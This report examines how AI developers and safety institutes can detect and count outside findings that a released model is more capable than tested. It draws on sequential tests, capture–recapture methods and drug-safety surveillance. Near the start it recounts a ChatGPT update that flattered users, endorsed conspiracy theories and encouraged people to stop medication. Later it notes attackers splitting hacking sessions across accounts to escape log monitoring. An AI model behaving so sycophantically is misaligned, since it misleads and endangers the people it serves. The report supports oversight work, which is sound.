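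Dai and colleagues give the example of an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 that made it flatter users, endorse conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication. No single complaint proved a general fault, but so many people posted similar ones that OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. They point out that this problem was unusually easy to share because the answers were often funny or shocking. A fault that affected few people, or was dull to read about, might have gone unnoticed.

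Somebody also has to analyse the reports together. Doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, but only an analysis of many reports showed that the raised risk was confined to younger men. The US agency that collects complaints about banks passes each one to the bank concerned, which must reply. Academics have found worrying patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation prompted by such patterns.

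Suggested methods of analysis include a sequential test, which updates the evidence after every report while limiting the overall chance of a false alarm. Suppose a developer reported that its model succeeds at 20% of laboratory-planning tasks of a certain type, and would want to know if the true rate were 40%. A success is twice as likely at 40% as at 20%, so each success multiplies the evidence by 2. Each failure multiplies it by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The developer investigates if the running product reaches 20. If the true rate is 20%, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many reports arrive.

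Four groups each make six attempts:

| Group | Successes out of 6 | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3.4 |
| Second | 2 | 4.3 |
| Third | 3 | 14.4 |
| Fourth | 3 | 48.7 |

No group's result is convincing alone, because a group would get three or more successes about 10% of the time if the true rate were 20%. Together, the four results easily justify an investigation.

This works only if groups report their failures too. If 40 groups each made six attempts at a true rate of 20%, about four would get at least three successes by luck. If only those four reported, the product would reach about 130 and the developer would investigate when there was nothing to find. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that reports can be biased and that people may try to manipulate the system. The developer can reduce the bias by asking groups to register before they start, and should treat a high product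 as a reason to run its own test, not as proof.

### What developers have promised

OpenAI accepts that outsiders may get more capability out of a model than it did. Its *Preparedness Framework* describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". OpenAI also promises to "monitor the technical landscape for changes to the elicitation techniques" and to "reassess our evaluations as needed". It could keep that promise by improving the tests for its next model without re-testing the current one. The framework's examples of covered deployments include new models, updates and changed conditions of use, but not a new outside result about an unchanged model.

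OpenAI makes a firmer promise about safeguards. If it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, it will "validate the information being received and review the sufficiency of our safeguards". Nothing in the framework's section on measuring capabilities is as specific about outside evidence.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, comes closer to setting a trigger for re-evaluation. It explains how the company complies with the EU code and California's law, and it says OpenAI "may from time to time conduct lighter-touch model evaluations at appropriate trigger points", including when it has "reason to believe a model's risk profile may have materially changed". The university group's result could count as such a reason, but "may" leaves the decision to OpenAI.

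For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI says it "will" update its report after a risk assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Its examples are further training, riskier uses or integrations, and a serious incident. It omits the EU code's example of a material improvement in evaluation methods, which is more relevant to outside findings. OpenAI still has a duty to update its report in that case, because it has signed the code and its own examples are not a complete list.

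These promises may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases. If OpenAI publishes the scores and thresholds in its safety cases, outsiders can tell when a result contradicts one.

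Anthropic relies more on a regular schedule. In the version of its RSP that took effect in February 2026, it committed to a Risk Report every three to six months covering "all publicly deployed models", according to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. An outside result about an older model would therefore be relevant to the next report as long as the model was still available. If the result appeared the day after a report, the next scheduled one could be six months away. Anthropic can also act between reports, and in May 2026 it refined its "approach to off-cycle updates regarding the risks of individual models" (per its change log).

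Google has the same duty as OpenAI and Anthropic to update its reports under the EU code, whatever its own framework promises.

### Judging one's own case

Every false alarm takes up a developer's staff time, causes delays and loses it sales, while other people bear much of the harm from a miss. The developer therefore has a reason to prefer the cutoff of 8 successes when 6 would be better for the public. Its incentives reverse when a high score helps it sell a product. OpenAI publicly disputed ARC Prize's low score for GPT-5.6 Sol on puzzle games, but a developer has no commercial reason to dispute a low score for dangerous hacking.

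Reorganisations can also make it unclear who at a company is responsible for such judgements. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Outside evaluators are not fully independent if they rely on the developer for access. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

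Other testers may need the developer's permission even to use a public model. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that either restrict benchmarking or forbid competing uses in language broad enough to discourage benchmarking. They propose a regulatory safe harbour for good-faith testing.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate.

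A developer can make its decisions easier to trust by publishing its scoring rule and cutoffs before any report arrives. It can also publish the outcome of each check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) already has a change log, which would be a convenient place to record an outside score and explain why the company accepted or rejected it.

The most useful outside check would be for a safety institute to re-examine some of the findings that the developer rejected. Suppose a developer rejects 20 findings in a year, 4 of them wrongly. An institute that picked 5 of the 20 at random would have a 72% chance of including at least one that was wrongly rejected. Running 20 exercises for each of the 5 findings would cost about $1,000 in total.

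## Estimating what the channels miss

A developer can count the capability findings that its searches and reporting programme bring in, but it can't tell from that count how many others exist. Ten findings in a year could be nearly all of them or one in twenty. Public health agencies have the same problem when they count cases of a disease, and a developer or safety institute can borrow several of their methods for estimating how many go uncounted.

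### How public health judges a surveillance system

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, by German, Lee and colleagues, lists nine attributes to assess in a system that tracks a disease. Four of these (simplicity, flexibility, data quality and stability) mostly concern how well the system runs. The other five are more useful for judging what it misses.

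| Attribute | Meaning for a disease | Possible measure for capability findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of all cases that the system detects | Genuine findings recorded, divided by the estimated total |
| Predictive value | Share of reported cases that are real | Share of alerts and reports that pass the developer's checks |
| Timeliness | Time between steps, such as first symptoms and report | Days from publication to log entry, and from log entry to a test |
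| Representativeness | Whether recorded cases resemble all cases | Mix of dangers, languages and types of finder, compared with a separate sample |
| Acceptability | Willingness of people to take part | Share of known finders who told the developer before publishing |

If A is the number of genuine findings recorded, B the number of false alarms and C the number of findings missed, then

sensitivity = A / (A + C)

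predictive value = A / (A + B)

A developer can count A and B in its own log. If it recorded 38 genuine findings and 152 false alarms, the predictive value is 20%. The developer has to estimate C by other means.

German and colleagues warn that raising sensitivity may lower predictive value, and CDC notes that investigating false alarms can be expensive. German and colleagues also point out that a system with low sensitivity can still reveal trends if the sensitivity stays constant. Trends are of limited use to an AI developer, though, because a single missed finding may undermine a safety case.

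How fast a system needs to be depends on what can happen during the delay. In one study that German and colleagues cite, health officials typically learned of a case of shigellosis, a contagious gut infection, 11 days after symptoms began. By then the patient could have infected others, and they could have infected more people. For a dangerous scaffold, the speed needed depends on how soon other people could copy it.

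Asking for reports can find more cases than waiting for them. In Kentucky in 1983, health staff asked for reports of hepatitis A, which cost about $4,300 directly. They found nine more cases than the usual system would have, and treating those patients' contacts prevented an estimated seven infections. An AI developer could similarly write every month to the few dozen groups known to build strong scaffolds.

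### How much voluntary reporting misses

Most harmful drug reactions never reach a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated what share of the reactions found by intensive monitoring were missing from the ordinary reporting system. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Serious reactions were missed only somewhat less often, with a median of 85% across 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

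A legal duty to report may not reduce underreporting much. Canada has required hospitals to report serious drug reactions since December 2019. Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues (2024), in *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals*, examined 500 randomly chosen records from one Quebec hospital, half from before 2020 and half from 2020 and 2021. They found 302 serious events and no evidence that anyone had reported any of them to Health Canada, the regulator.

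The hospital's internal registry listed 76 reports sent in the first two years of the law, when it had about 32,000 stays. If the sampled stays from 2020 and 2021 were typical, there were about 20,700 serious events in those two years, so staff reported roughly 1 in 270. However, the study counted any serious medical problem in a patient taking medication unless something ruled the drug out. The hospital specialises in heart and lung disease, so many of these events probably had other causes and gave doctors no reason to suspect a drug.

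Some voluntary systems do much better. Miller, McNeil and colleagues found in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* that the US system for vaccine reactions captured 47% of cases of intussusception, a bowel blockage, after rotavirus vaccination. Rates can vary widely even for similar reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which the national programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of a life-threatening skin reaction. At one Australian centre, staff filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs.

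A developer therefore shouldn't assume that it misses 94% of capability findings. Many finders want publicity, unlike doctors reporting a side effect, so a literature search may catch a larger share of findings than the share of side effects that reaches drug regulators. A private reporting form could catch a smaller share. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites the team's earlier review, which found a strong link between under-reporting and what health professionals knew and thought about reporting. Longpre and colleagues found that lack of awareness is a problem among AI researchers too.

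### Estimating the total from two channels

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, on overlapping lists of patients.

Suppose a developer's literature search finds 30 capability findings in a year, outsiders report 20, and 12 appear in both lists. The developer knows of 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 findings. The search caught 12 of the 20 that outsiders reported, or 60%. If it also caught 60% of all findings, the total is

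N = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

and both channels missed about 12. The search has a sensitivity of 60%, the reporting programme 40%, and the two together 76%.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. In *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) give a formula that corrects for small-sample bias, which lowers the estimated total slightly to 49. Their preferred type of 95% interval runs from about 42 to 76, so the channels could have missed about 4 to 38 findings.

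Matching errors also affect the estimate. If staff failed to notice that two reports described findings already in the literature, the overlap would fall from 12 to 10 and the estimate would rise to 60. Both lists should cover the same period, contain only findings that passed the developer's checks, and stay open long enough to include papers that take longer to publish.

*Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* shows how large the correction can be. In Italy's Marche region, doctors watch for sudden limb weakness in children because it can be a sign of polio. Routine phone surveillance put the rate at 0.54 cases a year per 100,000 children. Comparing its data with hospital records raised the estimate to 3.84, which means the phone system had detected about 14% of cases.

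### When both channels find the same things

The estimate of 50 assumes that the reporting programme is equally likely to catch findings the search caught and findings it missed, which is unlikely. A striking result from a well-known group is easy to find, and its authors probably know whom to contact at the developer. Both channels may miss an obscure result in a language the developer's staff do not read. The overlap between the channels then makes the search look more thorough than it is, so the estimated total is too low.

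Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies*, express this with a ratio, φ. Here, φ is the chance that outsiders report a finding that the search caught, divided by the chance that they report one that it missed. With the numbers above, their formula becomes

N = 30 + 20φ

Outsiders reported 12 (40%) of the 30 findings that the search caught, and 8 that it missed. If they also reported 40% of all the findings the search missed, it missed 20 and the total is 50. If they reported only 20% of them, it missed 40 and the total is 70.

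| φ | Share of the search's misses that outsiders reported | Estimated total | Missed by both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 40 | 2 |
| 1 | 40% | 50 | 12 |
| 2 | 20% | 70 | 32 |
| 4 | 10% | 110 | 72 |

All four rows fit the data equally well, so the developer should publish a range, not a single number. Zhang and colleagues note that values above 1 are common in practice. A value below 1 is possible if many finders report privately and never publish. The developer can at least avoid creating overlap itself. If staff find a preprint and ask its author to fill in the reporting form, the developer should count the finding only as a result of the search.

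*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reports that using at least three sources is strongly recommended, since a third can help show whether the other two are related. Evaluators' reports could be the third source for AI. But Zhang and colleagues show that even with extra sources, the method still requires an assumption that can't be tested. When one source referred some of its cases to another in simulated data, none of the standard models captured the true relationship.

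### Asking a random sample

The assumption behind the simple estimate holds if one of the two sources is a random sample, drawn without regard to what the other has found. Doerfler and colleagues used such a sample to estimate how many breast cancer patients in Atlanta had relapsed. They combined reports that registry staff had validated with a review of the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients.

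Nobody has a register of capability findings from which to draw a sample, but a developer that runs its own model has a list of customers. Suppose 3,000 of them use the model for long agent tasks, and the developer already knows of 20 findings from this group. It picks 300 at random, asks what they have achieved, and learns of 4 findings it did not know about. Each customer in the sample represents ten, so the estimate is

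N = 20 + 4 / 0.1 = 60

with about 40 findings still unknown before the survey. The standard error is about 19, so the developer would learn little more than that it was missing a lot.

*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) sets conditions for surveys of this kind. The organisers should contact the sample only after voluntary reporting for the period has closed, so that the survey doesn't affect who reports. Nearly everyone contacted must agree to take part. AI developers would struggle to get such high participation, because a company whose scaffold is its main product has good reason to refuse. Such a company might answer a safety institute that promised to pass on only the total.

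### Timing known findings and planting new ones

A developer can measure how long it takes to notice outside findings by taking a list compiled by someone else, such as a safety institute, and checking when it first logged each finding. A list it compiled itself would leave out any findings it had never noticed.

Suppose the list has ten findings. The developer logged eight of them 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 14, 20 and 41 days after publication, and after 90 days it still had not logged the other two. The median delay for the eight is 7.5 days, but that leaves out the two worst failures. Counting them as delays of more than 90 days raises the median to 11.5. The developer should also time the later steps separately, because searching more often won't help much if a finding is logged within a week but isn't tested for another two months.

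Hiding known papers in a batch of search results tests only the screening step. To test the whole process, a safety institute could pay a group to get a new result from a released model, then have the group publish it on an ordinary blog or send it through the public form. Only one or two senior people at the developer would know about the exercise. The institute would see whether anyone logged the result, replied to the group, tested it and told the person responsible for the safety case.

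The planted result should be genuine, because a fake paper would mislead others who search the literature. It should concern a harmless capability, such as solving puzzles, with an invented threshold that the developer has agreed to treat as real. To see whether the checks reject false reports, the institute can send a few fabricated ones through the private form, where nobody else would read them.

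Ten planted findings a year would give a useful but imprecise estimate of the share the developer catches. If the developer caught all ten, the institute could be 95% confident that the developer catches at least 74% of findings of that kind. If the developer missed one, that figure would fall to 61%. The planted findings should vary in language, source and clarity, because ten well-written English blog posts would test only whether the developer catches the easiest ones.

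### What no channel sees well

Capture–recapture estimates include only findings that had some chance of appearing in one of the channels. If an intelligence agency held another 30 findings and told nobody, the developer would still count 30 findings in the literature, 20 in reports and 12 in both, and estimate a total of 50.

States, criminals and companies protecting their scaffolds all have strong reasons to keep their findings secret. A safety institute may not hear of a new hacking method even from its own country's intelligence agency. Victims or the police may recover some of a criminal group's tools, but only after an attack. A company might disclose a score under a confidentiality agreement.

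If these groups use a model on the developer's servers, the developer can search its logs for unusually long or successful hacking sessions. The developer may not recognise them, since an attacker can split the work among several accounts or do some of it with another model.

Private changes to downloadable models are even harder to detect. If someone fine-tunes a copy on secret data and never uploads the result, the developer has no customer list to sample or logs to search.

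### Allowing for missed findings in safety margins

An empty log is reassuring only if the developer has measured how much its channels catch. Suppose there are five material findings about a model, and the channels catch or miss each one independently. Channels with a sensitivity of 76% would miss all five less than once in 1,000 times, but channels with a sensitivity of 6%, as in the median drug study, would miss all five 73% of the time.

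The size of the missed gains matters more for a safety margin than their number. If missed findings are similar in size to known ones, and the developer has missed 12 of 50, there is a 24% chance that the largest gain is one it missed. If the true total is 70, it has missed 32, and the chance rises to 46%. A margin that only just covers the largest known gain is therefore too small. The real risk is probably higher, because people have more reason to hide a large gain than a small one.

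A developer has no sample to extrapolate from for states and criminal groups, so it should start from what they could afford. In AISI's illustration, each doubling of the token budget adds about 5.4 points on hacking tasks. An attacker who used 16 times as many tokens as the developer would gain about 22 points from the four doublings. That is more than twice the hypothetical developer's 9-point margin, so the developer should either strengthen its safeguards before release or test at the larger budget to see whether the gain is real.

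A developer that runs its own model can accept a somewhat smaller margin if planted findings show that it notices new results quickly and can restrict access in time. If it releases the weights, the margin needs to cover from the first day whatever people will manage to do with the model for as long as they keep copies, including after fine-tuning the developer will never hear about.
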